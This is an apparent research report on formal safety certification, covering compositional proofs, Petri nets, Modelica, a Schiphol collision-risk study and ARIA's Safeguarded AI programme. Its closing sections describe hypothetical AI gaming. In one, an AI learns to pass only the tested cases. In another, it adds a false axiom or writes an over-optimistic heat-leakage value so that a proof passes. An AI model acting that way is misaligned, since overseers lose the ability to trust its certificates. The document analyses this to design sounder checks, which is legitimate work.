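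Another method divides the space into boxes and keeps splitting each box until it can either prove that the conditions hold there or find a violation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) runs this kind of search on graphics processors and tests it on six systems. Its conclusion describes large networks of connected systems as a fundamental challenge, because the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. HASH's model of eight trucks has at least 152 variables. Halving each variable's range once would give about 6 × 10⁴⁵ boxes.

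Some systems have a structure that makes it unnecessary to check most cases. For example, raising the outside temperature never makes a cold box colder, so checking the hottest and coldest possible weather covers everything in between. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property, called monotonicity, to certify larger systems.

The more general solution is again to certify the parts and combine the results. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls building a single certificate for a large network intractable. Compositional methods scale well, but they usually require precise equations for every part, which engineers often don't have. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) instead builds a certificate for each part from data and combines them using a small-gain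 condition. This condition still requires the parts to affect each other weakly enough.

### What AI provers change

AI systems now write proofs of research-level mathematics that proof-checking programs accept. This could greatly reduce the effort of verification, because finding the right invariant is often the hard part. Ammann notes that verified software has withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but that the effort of proving software correct has scaled poorly with its size. ARIA's programme is a bet that AI will change this.

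The water tank and its controller show why AI suits the task. The proof needed the condition that the level is never more than one unit above the stored level. Once someone proposes this condition, a program can check it against all 81 combinations of level and memory almost instantly. An AI could safely propose a thousand other conditions first, because the checker would reject the wrong ones. An AI could also propose invariants like those Dardik and Kang had to write by hand for the MongoDB protocol.

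AI provers also weaken one argument for working in parts. If an AI can find a good invariant for the whole system, nobody has to list the joint states or write contracts. Dividing the system would still make proofs shorter and keep most of them valid when someone replaces a refrigerator. But if a new proof takes almost no effort to find, dividing the system mainly saves time checking proofs.

That time could become the bottleneck. Ammann wants infrastructure for proofs and models that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, with many checkers running in parallel. The length of a proof depends on the method as well as on the problem. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a basic method behind many automatic solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to show that *n* + 1 boxes don't fit into *n* slots that hold one box each, while a method that supports counting has short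 proofs of this. An AI can therefore save far more time by switching to a better method than by only searching faster.

For some problems there may be no better method. Many neural certificates are far easier to check than to find, as Ammann says of them in general, but Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking piecewise-linear neural Lyapunov functions, the kind Hyperlyve uses, is co-NP-complete. A single bad state is enough to show that such a function is wrong. But if NP and co-NP are different, as most theorists believe, every proof system leaves some correct functions without a short proof.

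Undecidability is a harder limit still. Some safe hybrid systems of the kind that imitates counters have no proof of safety for an AI to find, however capable it is. If they all had one, an algorithm could run any such system while searching through all possible proofs. It would eventually find either a bad state or a proof, so it could always tell whether the system is safe, which Turing showed to be impossible.

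An AI can't compress a wide interface beyond a certain point either. A good prover can sometimes cover 10²⁰ cases with one argument, but only if the cases follow a pattern. If a clinic reads 40 yes-or-no signals, its contract has to specify which of the roughly one trillion combinations are acceptable. For most possible sets of combinations, this takes about 137 gigabytes in any notation, because there are too few shorter descriptions for each set to have its own.

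Engineers rarely build systems as patternless as that, and an AI could help them find a simpler interface. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues describe finding a good way to divide a model that arrives in one piece as an open problem, and *Compositional Reachability in Petri Nets* (Rathke, Sobociński and Stephens, 2014) also leaves this choice to a person. An AI could try many divisions and keep the one with the narrowest interfaces. It could also suggest changing the system. If the clinics in the 20-clinic chain reacted only to the total number of orders and not to each other's exact states, checking each clinic case by case would take 1,720 cases instead of 10²⁰.

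## Where are these formalisms already used, and what does the record show?

Engineers have used most of these formalisms for decades, mainly to design and simulate machines. Proofs are less common, and they usually cover a single part or one well-defined rule. A general-purpose AI does not choose the actions in any of the uses below.

### Energy in machines and cells

Programs such as 20-sim, which grew out of work at the University of Twente, let engineers draw a bond graph and simulate it directly. They use these programs for robots and other machines that combine mechanics, electronics and software. Engineers don't have to decide in advance whether a motor's equations take voltage as the input and give current, or the other way round, because the program works out the direction for each part once the parts are connected. It can also detect stores of energy that aren't independent, such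 as two masses bolted together. The result is a simulation, not a proof, although the power at every junction balances by construction.

Robot control has more proofs. In 1981 Morikazu Takegaki and Suguru Arimoto showed that a robot arm settles at its target if its motors cancel gravity and imitate a spring and damper at each joint. The proof is a version of the energy inequality and holds for any number of joints. The German Aerospace Center later extended the approach to flexible joints and used it on its seven-jointed lightweight arms. These proofs apply to equations of the arm that leave out details such as the delay between measurements.

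Power converters change one voltage into another by switching transistors thousands of times a second. Researchers have designed passivity-based controllers for these converters and proved stability, usually for equations that average out the switching. Many of the experiments test a single converter in a laboratory.

Railways offer a better example of composition. In 1995 several new locomotives in Switzerland shut themselves down because their power electronics interacted badly with the supply network. Swiss Federal Railways came to require that new trains behave passively above a certain frequency where they connect to the overhead line. A manufacturer can check this for one locomotive without seeing anyone else's designs. In the linear models engineers use for this, adding passive trains to a passive network can't make an oscillation grow at those frequencies. This is a compositional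 guarantee that an operator relies on, though it covers only electrical oscillations.

Biologists use bond graphs too. In a chemical reaction, the effort is chemical potential, in joules per mole, and the flow is in moles per second, so their product is again power. Peter Gawthrop, Edmund Crampin and others have modelled enzymes, ion pumps and heart cells this way.

The method catches a mistake that is easy to make when fitting each reaction separately. Suppose a cell turns substance A into B, B into C, and C back into A. From three separate experiments, a modeller estimates that at equilibrium there is twice as much B as A, twice as much C as B, and twice as much C as A. The first two estimates imply four times as much C as A, so the three can't all be right. A model that used all three would run round the cycle forever without an energy supply. A bond graph rules this out because it gives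 each substance a single potential.

Bond graphs also helped explain why some models of the heart's electrical signal drift during long simulations. The formalism proved something useful about the models, though not about hearts themselves. The models contain hidden conserved quantities, the chemical counterpart of place invariants in a Petri net. If the modeller adds a pacing current without saying which ions carry it, every heartbeat shifts one of these quantities a little.

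### Modelica

Modelica is the main open language for connecting models of physical components in industry. Engineers have used it since the late 1990s to simulate cars, power plants and buildings, sometimes with more than 100,000 equations. Each component model lists its own equations without fixing which variables are inputs.

A physical connector in Modelica usually has two kinds of variables, "potential" and "flow". When an engineer joins connectors, Modelica sets their potential variables equal and makes their flow variables add up to zero. For heat, the joined parts share a temperature, and whatever heat leaves one part enters the others, so the connection itself can't create energy.

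The resistor in Modelica's standard library accepts a negative resistance, which turns it into a source of power. Modelica doesn't require components to be passive, so users can rely on the bounds for connected passive systems only if someone has checked that each component is passive.

Since 2007 the language has also required each component to have the right number of equations for its unknowns. This property does carry over to the whole model when components are joined. But a model with as many equations as unknowns may still have no solution. If an engineer connects an ideal 12-volt battery in parallel with an ideal 9-volt one, both components are valid and the counts still match, but the same voltage would have to be both 12 and 9.

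Companies often want to share a model without revealing its equations, and they can do this by exporting it as a black box using a related standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface. When each box runs its own solver, the boxes exchange values only at agreed times and use old values in between. The power leaving one box may then differ from the power arriving at the next, so connecting two good models can create energy in the simulation.

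### Factories, offices and railways

Petri nets have a stronger record of proof, because engineers often ask whether a process can get stuck. Suppose two production lines share a robot and a press. The first line takes the robot and then the press, and the second takes them in the reverse order. Neither line can get stuck when it runs alone, but when both run, the first can hold the robot while the second holds the press, and each waits forever for the other.

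Since the 1990s, researchers have developed ways to find such deadlocks from the structure of a net and prevent them by adding places. Here, one extra place with a single permit is enough. A job takes the permit before its first machine and returns it once it has both machines. Any job that holds only one machine therefore also holds the permit. No other job can hold just the second machine, because that would require the permit, and no other job can hold both, because the first job has one of them. The second machine must therefore be free. The published examples are mostly small, with a handful of robots, machines and products.

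Office processes are more numerous but simpler. A workflow net describes how something like an insurance claim moves from start to finish. The net is sound if every claim can always be completed, nothing is left over at the end, and every task is possible in at least one case. Dirk Fahland and colleagues checked 735 industrial process models for soundness and found that each check could take a few milliseconds. One of their methods uses composition by dividing a process into fragments with a single entry and a single exit and checking each one separately. Soundness checks can find mistakes that matter to users. An earlier study of 604 process models supplied with SAP's business software found errors in at least 34.

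Soundness covers only the order of tasks. If two managers must approve each large claim but the company has only one, the net can be sound while every large claim waits forever.

Process mining builds a model from computer records of past cases. The Inductive Miner algorithm repeatedly splits the records and builds a net from blocks, which it joins in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or as loops. Each way of joining keeps the net sound, so nobody has to check the result for soundness. But a sound model can still describe the actual process poorly. Many commercial tools use simpler diagrams that only show which task followed which.

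In railway signalling, researchers have used Petri nets to model the rules that stop trains from entering occupied track, and stochastic Petri nets to estimate how often radio failures would delay trains. The basic safety rule, that two trains never share a section of track, is easy to prove. Each section is either free or occupied, and a train moves forward by taking the "free" token of the next section and returning the one for the section it leaves. For every section, free + occupied = 1 is therefore a place invariant, which rules out two trains in the same section. Nets joined at places keep the invariants that match there, so the proof still holds when someone adds another hundred sections.

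The same net allows two trains to meet head-on in neighbouring sections of a single track, where they can't collide but also can't move. Proving that trains eventually arrive requires looking at the whole line and its timetable. Real signalling software is much more complicated than this net. Some of the best-known proofs about it, such as those for the driverless Paris Métro line 14, used a different method called B.

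### A collision-risk study at Schiphol

Collision-risk studies for air traffic are the closest precedent for ARIA's use of SDCPNs. *Risk based decision support for new air traffic operations* (Speijker, 2007) reports a study that the Dutch aviation authority and air traffic control centre requested for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

The authority was considering a proposal to use runway 22 in worse weather. Pilots who couldn't see the runway at a height of 350 feet had to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a missed approach. The proposal would lower this height to 200 feet. The danger came from runway 19R, because the lines of the two runways cross beyond their far ends. If aircraft on both runways miss their approaches at about the same time and fly straight ahead, they head for the same point. Aircraft from runway 22 are supposed to turn left 63° to avoid this, but their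 crews may need 30 to 40 seconds before they can start the turn. With the lower height, they would start climbing later and come closer to the other aircraft's path.

The analysts, at the Netherlands' National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR), used a dynamically coloured Petri net, which is an SDCPN without the continuous noise. Their model of two aircraft had 30 modules, with 11 for each aircraft's pilots, equipment and movement, and eight for things both aircraft share, such as the controller and the radar. Composition helped in building the model, as it had with a smaller net for converging runways, described in *Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets for Air Traffic Management Safety Purposes* (Everdij, Blom and Klompstra, 1997). A later research project, HYBRIDGE, planned to start from an existing net of this type because developing a new one is so complex.

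Turning missed approaches are rare, so the analysts used records of aircraft turning after take-off instead. Pilots at NLR estimated how long each cockpit task takes.

NLR's software then calculated the chance of a collision given that both aircraft miss their approaches. It treats a collision as the moment the position of one aircraft relative to the other enters a box based on the sizes of the two aircraft. Adding up the rate of entry over time gives the expected number of collisions. The analysts repeated this for 12 pairs of aircraft types and 16 scenarios, and weighted each pair by how often it occurs. Four of the cases determine the main result.

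| Aircraft from 22 | Aircraft from 19R | Share of double missed approaches | Collision risk at 350 feet | Collision risk at 200 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turns | turns | 68% | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 91 million |
| turns | goes straight | 17% | 1 in 5.9 million | 1 in 4.3 million |
| goes straight | turns | 12% | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 8.3 million |
| goes straight | goes straight | 3% | 1 in 280 | 1 in 280 |

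Under the study's central assumptions, both aircraft miss their approaches about 1.2 times in 10,000. Multiplying this by the average risk gives a collision probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per approach, or about one collision in 7,700 years at the traffic levels in the study. The result is the same for both heights. It is below the limit of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had proposed for accidents that air traffic management contributes to.

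Nearly all of that risk comes from the last row of the table. Lowering the height increases the risk when the aircraft from runway 22 turns, but those cases contribute less than a thousandth of the total. The study also found that giving the two runways different final climb heights cuts the risk by a factor of at least 36, but the analysts calculated this only for the case in which both aircraft turn, which is one of those same low-risk cases.

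The total also depends heavily on the analysts' assumptions. They assumed that 15% of aircraft missing an approach to runway 22 go straight, and 20% of those from 19R, then multiplied the two to get a 3% share for both going straight. If every straight climb from 22 coincided with one from 19R, the share would be 15% and the total risk would be five times as high, which is above the limit. A controller who notices the first aircraft going straight and turns the second would lower the share.

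Speijker gives a range of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the upper end exceeds the limit. These figures match the results of changing one input at a time. The upper figure comes from raising the rate of missed approaches on 19R from 0.2% to 1%. With all five inputs at the study's own worst values, its formula gives about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, more than 50 times the limit. The published range doesn't include this unlikely combination.

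The comparison between the two heights is more reliable than either figure, because an error in the rate of missed approaches multiplies both by the same amount. The aviation authority had chosen to judge the proposal mainly by this comparison, with the limit as an additional check. The study found the change "risk neutral", provided that controllers turn aircraft from 19R whenever one from 22 goes straight. It also recommended keeping records of missed approaches on runway 22 and redesigning the charts, because the existing ones could mislead pilots about where to turn.

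According to Speijker, the authority and the control centre used the results directly. *Accident risk assessment of simultaneous converging instrument approaches* (Blom, Klompstra and Bakker, 2003) also compared the operation with American criteria and found situations that break those criteria but are no riskier than similar ones that meet them. This gave regulators a reason to consider a change that a fixed rule would have excluded.

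### Errors in the model, and in the experts

The Schiphol study's assessment of modelling error was mostly qualitative. The model assumes, for example, that the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems are off and that pilots never spot each other. The analysts concluded that every assumption with a noticeable effect makes the modelled risk too high.

Everdij, Blom and Stroeve (2006) quantified such errors in *Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk*, using a hypothetical example of two streams of aircraft flying in opposite directions at the same height. They listed 162 assumptions in their Petri net model, of which 89 were parameter values. The other 73 included leaving out a conflict-warning system and assuming that aircraft never run out of fuel.

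For each of those 73, experts estimate the probability *p* that the assumption is false and the factor *q* by which the risk would then change. The expected risk is multiplied by

1 + *p*(*q* − 1)

For example, if an assumption has an 80% chance of being false, and the risk would be a tenth as large if it were false, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.28.

With the two streams 25 km apart, they expected the real risk to be 3.5 times lower than the model's estimate. Their 95% interval runs from 12.2 times lower than this corrected figure to 4.5 times higher, so the real risk could still be about 1.3 times the model's estimate. The interval is probably too narrow, because only the uncertainty in the 89 parameter values contributes to its width. The other 73 assumptions shift the estimate but add no uncertainty, even though experts had to guess their effects. Still, the analysis is much more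 open about error than a single number would be, and a regulator can use it to see which assumptions to examine first.

Simulation can also correct experts. Blom, Stroeve and de Jong, in *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, modelled an aircraft that taxis across a runway while another takes off. Their net covers ten kinds of agents, seven of them human. Collisions are so rare that they had to speed up the simulation by a factor of 100,000 to a million. They did this by running it separately under different conditions, such as a working or broken alarm, and combining the results.

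In the simulation, the runway controller does much less than the taxiing pilot to prevent collisions in good visibility, although experts in an earlier assessment had judged that both the pilots and the controller do a lot. When a taxiing pilot mistakes the runway crossing for an ordinary taxiway, the risk of a collision is 1.7 in 10,000 if everyone is watching for conflicts, 2.3 in 10,000 if the controller isn't, and 94 in 10,000 if the taxiing pilot isn't. Many of the controller's instructions come after the pilots have already solved the problem, and many others come too late. The paper doesn't correct these figures for modelling error, so they are results about the model.

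NLR has since published *Stochastically and Dynamically Coloured Petri net model of ACAS operations*, in which Netjasov, Vidosavljevic and colleagues present a full SDCPN of airborne collision avoidance. Ink & Switch argues that air traffic is exactly the class of system ARIA's programme targets, and that the only difference is that neural networks replace human operators and fixed procedures as the controller.

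The model of a pilot needs only a few beliefs and reaction times, because a pilot has a narrow task and a published procedure to follow. Nobody has an equally simple model of what a general AI might do. The proof about the cold box didn't need such a model, because it covered every dispatcher whose journeys last ten hours or less. A collision-risk study can't do the same, because it needs a probability for each thing the controller might do.

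### Software based on category theory

AlgebraicJulia is a family of free software packages that apply category theory to scientific models. The Topos Institute's *Software* lists packages for joining Petri nets, dynamical systems and models of individual agents. Epidemics have been the main test case. In 2022 Sophie Libkind and colleagues published a framework for building epidemic models quickly from smaller Petri nets. One example built with this software recreates COEXIST, a British COVID-19 model, by joining copies of a net for one age group to nets for infection between groups.

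Public health modellers more often draw stock-and-flow diagrams, with boxes for groups of people and arrows for movement between them. The epidemiological modeller Nathaniel Osgood, John Baez and colleagues built a package called StockFlow for joining these diagrams. Their main example, a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada, combines separate diagrams for the course of the disease, vaccination and people who never develop symptoms.

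In both cases composition is useful because a modeller can change the vaccination diagram without rewriting the rest. The output is still a simulation, and rebuilding a known model shows only that it can be expressed in the software. It would be more convincing to give teams with and without the software the same task and compare their times and error counts, but no such comparison seems to exist.

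There is not much sign of wide use either. Ecosyste.ms' *AlgebraicDynamics.jl*, an automated record of one package's code repository, lists 17 contributors and 72 stars, a rough measure of interest. This is weak evidence, because people can use free software without any public record. In July 2026, a British team of epidemiologists wrote in Epirecipes' *Composable disease modelling* that no toolkit yet connects the existing tools into a composable system for responding to outbreaks. But they are trying to build one, so there is some outside demand for composition.

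The clearest outside user is the drug company Merck, known as MSD outside North America. *AlgebraicAgents.jl* (Bíma, Wu and Ritter, 2026) presents a package that builds on ideas from AlgebraicJulia and can include some of its models. Bíma, Wu and Ritter have used it to model how medicines move from research to market. A single model can combine differential equations, scheduled events and simulated people, which is close to the mixture a vaccine chain needs.

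The package makes joining models easy. Each part, called an agent, only has to provide its current simulated time and be able to take another step. The program repeatedly advances whichever agents are furthest behind. Suppose a truck model takes three-hour steps and a cold-box model takes one-hour steps. After the first round, the truck model is at hour 3 and the box model is at hour 1. When the box model next reads the truck's temperature, it may get the value for hour 3, unless the modeller has added a rule for estimating values in between.

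Bíma and colleagues left out the strict interfaces of AlgebraicDynamics.jl because these get in the way when people are still working out what a model should contain. In their package, any agent can read or change the state of any other. Modellers can draw wires between agents, but the wires document connections without restricting access. That is a sensible choice for exploring ideas, but compositional guarantees depend on enforced interfaces. An engineer who had proved that a cold box stays below 8°C would still have to search every other agent for code that changes the box's temperature.

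The company's models are private, and the paper gives no figures on whether they have led to faster or better decisions.

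## What has been built for AI safety so far, and can AI write the models?

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to turn these formalisms into a way of controlling AI. The programme has about a year left and has produced a body of theory and several free software tools for drawing and simulating models. One of its contractors has started pilots with companies. Nothing published so far describes an AI running a real supply chain, factory or power grid under a certificate.

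### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another AI within agreed limits by working out the consequences of its actions. Dalrymple expected to adapt existing AI models, some to help experts write the world model and the specification, and others to search for proofs. A training process would also turn a powerful AI into a network that is easier to verify. ARIA backed the programme with £59m, including £18m reserved for machine learning.

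Dalrymple also wanted to persuade governments and companies that they could restrict powerful AI to systems with proven limits and still profit from it. In a simple game-theory model, Dalrymple assumed people currently think this route would take 30 years and yield 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI. If successful demonstrations changed those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, each side would prefer the slower route as long as the others took it too.

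ARIA funded 22 projects to develop the theory, on subjects including category theory, probability and programming languages. Together they were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of them as closed by September 2026, including "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI". But a closed project hasn't necessarily failed. Jade Master, who co-led one of the seven, is still working on the programme.

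The machine-learning part ended in November 2025, shortly before the deadline for final proposals. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said ARIA would probably have chosen none of the teams. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models seemed likely to have most of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18m to tools.

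In early 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service while companies might still hold back the riskiest models, but it concluded that there was no longer a chance of that. Around the same time Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, took over as director. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

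A large share of the money is going to the new focus. In May 2026 ARIA offered £2.5m to £3.5m to each team building verified software, and £2m to £3m to a "red team" to attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. If all eight awards are roughly the size ARIA advertised, they total between a third and a half of the £59m. Innovate UK Business Connect lists another call that opened in September, with the first decisions due on 30 November.

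Verified software needs a world model too, but much of that model already exists. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall. A proof about a firewall has to cover the program, the processor and what an attacker can send. Programming languages and processors have written definitions that researchers can make precise, but a cold chain has nothing similar. Success in cybersecurity would therefore show that AI can produce very large proofs, but not that anyone can write a good model of a cold chain.

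Ammann still wants to reach a common substrate eventually, and the theory teams are looking for one. It would be a single framework in which people could define and combine differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other modelling languages. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most databases. Codd's model separated what the data mean from how a computer stores them, so companies could change the storage without rewriting every query. In their 2023 post, davidad and Lynch called for the same separation in world models.

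That framework is unfinished, so researchers who need models today must use an existing formalism. HASH chose SDCPNs, which are Petri nets whose tokens carry randomly changing data. In ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026), it argues that they suit virtually any cyber-physical domain, though it has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a platform that uses them. SDCPNs handle heat exchange awkwardly and need a probability for every human choice.

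### What people can use now

Petrinaut is HASH's free, browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, including SDCPNs. Anyone can open the gas delivery model, change the number of tankers and run it again. The largest published example models a chip factory, where batches of silicon wafers go through 28 steps on 16 shared machines. Maintenance delays production because the machine has to stop, but postponing maintenance causes defects that aren't found until the final inspection.

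The factory model doesn't allow workers to split a contaminated batch and save part of it. This simplification can change which policy looks better, although HASH says comparisons between policies remain valid because it applies to every scenario. For example, frequent maintenance might reduce production by 10 batches but prevent the loss of 12. If splitting would have saved half of those 12 anyway, frequent maintenance prevents the loss of only six and is the worse policy.

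Support for joining Petri nets came later than support for simulating them. In April 2026 the programme's code repository listed designs for composing nets, and for comparing two versions of a net, as in progress. By September HASH said its tools allowed "hierarchical use of existing models", which suggests that users can now put one net inside another. The theory behind such joins is still unfinished.

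Petrinaut can also do some checking. In autumn 2026 Master reported on Manifund that Petrinaut now uses Coherence Research's Monte Carlo method, which gives estimates. The safety logic and composition theorems, which could lead to proofs, are still only planned. Master's team also plans to extend region theory, a method for constructing a Petri net from a description of its intended behaviour, to SDCPNs. If that worked, a modeller could describe what a depot does and get a net guaranteed to match the description.

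The Topos Institute's CatColab supports more formalisms, but each in less depth. Several people can edit a model together in a browser. They first choose a logic, such as the one for Petri nets or for diagrams of cause and effect, and the program accepts only diagrams that make sense in that logic. It can simulate some of them, for example by turning a Petri net into rate equations. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* describes CatColab as part of a small group of interface projects within the programme, and says its collaboration with the others is at an early stage.

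A third program, alifib, is an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. It generalises string diagrams, in which each wire carries a value exactly once from one operation to the next, whereas most languages let a program copy or discard values freely. The single-use wires suit things like vaccine vials, which nobody can use twice.

A run of an alifib program is also a diagram, with one more dimension than the data. For example, a word made of the letters *a* and *b* is a one-dimensional diagram, a row of arrows. A rule that turns one word into another is two-dimensional, and so is a sequence of such changes. Alifib can therefore check the record of a run with the same method it uses to check the program. It runs in a browser, but its introductory example only rewrites such words, which is much simpler than modelling a cold chain.

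### Pilots in supply chains

HASH and the University of Oxford started a project called SAILS in 2025 to apply the approach to drug and chemical supply chains. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply chain professionals at more than 40 drug companies and related firms. HASH also built a library of supply chain processes and created artificial data for testing, because companies rarely share real data.

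One of the six uses the report proposes is close to the vaccine example. An AI would monitor the temperature of each shipment and predict whether it is likely to leave the allowed range. It could then suggest another route or a stop in cold storage. The world model would include the weather, the routes, how much heat the product can tolerate and whether a replacement is available.

HASH's path to that system has six stages. A company first combines its data, writes down how it makes decisions and improves its monitoring, then adds predictions. The AI starts recommending actions at the fifth stage and acts by itself only at the sixth. Many of the people HASH interviewed didn't want full automation soon. They wanted to check and edit an AI's decisions before it acted on them, which few existing products allow.

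The report says 2026 is the year for pilots with multinational companies. In June 2026, in ARIA's *HASH* (2026), HASH's technology chief, Ciaran Morinan, mentioned "the pilots we're running", but its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said the goal for the coming year was to move into real-world applications. Vilkinsons has also written on Ink & Switch's site that Petrinaut now powers real-world supply chain modelling on HASH's platform. None of these accounts names a customer, gives a result or describes a certificate. HASH offers the platform free to pilot partners and hopes to sell it to others, so independent results would be much stronger evidence than its own description of progress.

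In a separate ARIA project, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at Oxford planned to test AI systems for business processes with PRISM, a long-established checker for probabilistic models (University of Oxford, 2025). PRISM can calculate probabilities from all the states of a finite model, which gives stronger results than Monte Carlo sampling. However, this method excludes models with continuous temperatures unless someone first divides the temperatures into steps.

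### Can AI write the models?

The cancelled part of the programme would have adapted AI to help experts build world models. ARIA now depends on general-purpose models being good enough at this, which may well be a sensible bet. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a person two to 17 weeks. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a software library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

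In both cases the AI had an original to match, which someone modelling a cold chain doesn't have. Tests of AI-written models are therefore more relevant, although most published tests use AI systems that are now well out of date.

Petri nets for office work are among the easier models for AI to write. In 2024 Humam Kourani and colleagues asked 16 language models to turn descriptions of 20 business processes into formal models. Instead of drawing a net directly, the AI writes a short program that combines blocks, such as "do these in order" or "choose one of these". Every combination of the blocks gives a sound net, as with the Inductive Miner. If the program breaks a rule, the software returns the error message and the AI tries again. The AI can still make other mistakes, such as putting two tasks in the wrong order. The quality of the results varied a lot between language models.

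Physical models were harder for AI to write. In 2025 Hanlong Wan and colleagues tested AI on Modelica code for controlling heating and cooling in buildings. GPT-4o produced no working code without examples. With carefully written prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 got simple logic blocks right every time, and success rates for complete control modules reached 83%. People needed one to eight hours to repair each failure, but the average time to develop a module still fell from 10–20 hours to 4–6 hours. Worryingly, when the software searched a library for a similar block to copy, it sometimes returned an "or" block in place of an "and". A cooling system with that mistake might run normally in a simulation but switch on under the wrong conditions.

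AI can also write a world model and then use it to plan. A Google DeepMind team led by Wolfgang Lehrach tested this in 2025 with ten games, four of them invented for the study. The AI read the rules and some records of play, wrote a Python program that simulates the game, and corrected the program whenever its output didn't match the records. A standard search method then used the program to choose moves. This approach matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. The result is encouraging because the model is explicit and anyone can test it. However, games have complete written rules, which supply chains lack.

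HASH has built an AI assistant that helps people write SDCPNs in Petrinaut, but hasn't published figures on how often the assistant gets a model right. A good test would be to give an AI the records of a working depot, ask it for an SDCPN, and compare the net's predictions with weeks of data the AI hadn't seen. Nobody in the programme seems to have reported such a test yet.

Writing the models is difficult partly because much of the necessary information isn't written down. HASH's interviewees routinely correct their planning software by hand, for example because they know its forecasts for certain countries are always too high. Vilkinsons says a process that looks like ten steps on a chart may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Even a more capable AI can't deduce these details from records that leave them out. It would have to ask people, so HASH is also working on software in which an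 AI interviews experts and drafts a model from their answers.

### Learning the parts from data

When some terms in the equations are unknown, a neural network can learn them from measurements. A port-Hamiltonian neural network keeps the usual form of the equations but uses networks to supply unknown terms, such as the energy *H* and the losses *R*. The designer can have the network output a matrix *L* and set *R* = *LL*ᵀ. For any vector *z*, *z*ᵀ*Rz* is then the squared length of *L*ᵀ*z*, so it can't be negative, and the energy inequality holds even if the network is trained badly.

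In 2023, Cyrus Neary and Ufuk Topcu used port-Hamiltonian systems to model a larger system by learning its parts separately. They trained neural networks on simulated masses with springs and dampers, then joined the networks through their ports. The joined model predicted the larger system's behaviour without any training data from it. When they didn't know how the parts were connected, they could learn the connection from far less data than training a new model would need.

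Neary and Topcu also proved a bound on the error of the joined model in terms of the errors of its parts. The joined model is automatically cyclo-passive, which means it can't gain energy by returning to its starting state. Full passivity also requires *H* to have a lower bound, which a designer has to build into the network.

Joining parts like this can take them outside their training data. The sliding mass, released 1 m from its resting position, never moves further than that on its own, so a network's training data might include no greater displacement. If a passive device storing 1 J is attached, the mass could reach 1.22 m, where the network has no data on the spring. The equations still balance energy there, but the network's value for that energy may be wrong.

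Joined parts often also have constraints, such as the rule that the currents at a point in a circuit sum to zero. In 2024 Neary, Nathan Tsao and Topcu extended the method to cover these. Their networks predicted long runs of nonlinear circuits about ten times as accurately as a standard neural model. The team also trained models of the separate components of a small direct-current power grid, then joined those models to predict larger grids. All of these tests were simulations of smooth physics with no discrete decisions.

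### What a small checker leaves unchecked

The programme lets an untrusted AI propose anything and relies on a small checker, called the kernel in a proof assistant. The kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.

A kernel also makes cheating harder during training. An AI rewarded for passing tests may learn to recognise the tests and write code that works only for those cases. Dalrymple points out that a proof has to cover every case, so this trick fails. The person running the kernel still has to control the axioms, because an AI that could add "all vaccines are always cold" as an axiom could prove that claim simply by assuming it.

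| If an AI writes | A program can check that | It can't check that |
|---|---|---|
| a proof | every step is valid | the theorem is the one people needed |
| control software | it meets the specification | the specification covers everything that matters |
| a specification | at least one policy can satisfy it | it expresses what the health ministry meant |
| a world model | its parts fit together and its totals balance | real trucks and boxes behave that way |

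So the division works best for proofs. If the AI also writes the model, it can make the proof easier by making the model too optimistic. Suppose measurements of a cold box are consistent with any value of *k*, its rate of heat leakage, from 0.008 to 0.012 per hour. An AI that writes 0.008 into the model can certify journeys of 14 hours in air at 40°C. If *k* is actually 0.012, the vaccines warm past 8°C in less than ten hours. The kernel would still accept the proof because the proof itself is valid. It is safer for someone else to set the range and for the proof to cover all of it, which limits journeys to about nine hours.

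Mistakes in a specification can be just as hard to see. A rule that is too strict usually shows up quickly. For example, SAILS proposes that its temperature system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a shipment leaving its temperature range. Read literally, this rule would forbid loading a truck, since a box is safer in the cold store. A program looking for an acceptable delivery plan would find none, and someone would fix the rule.

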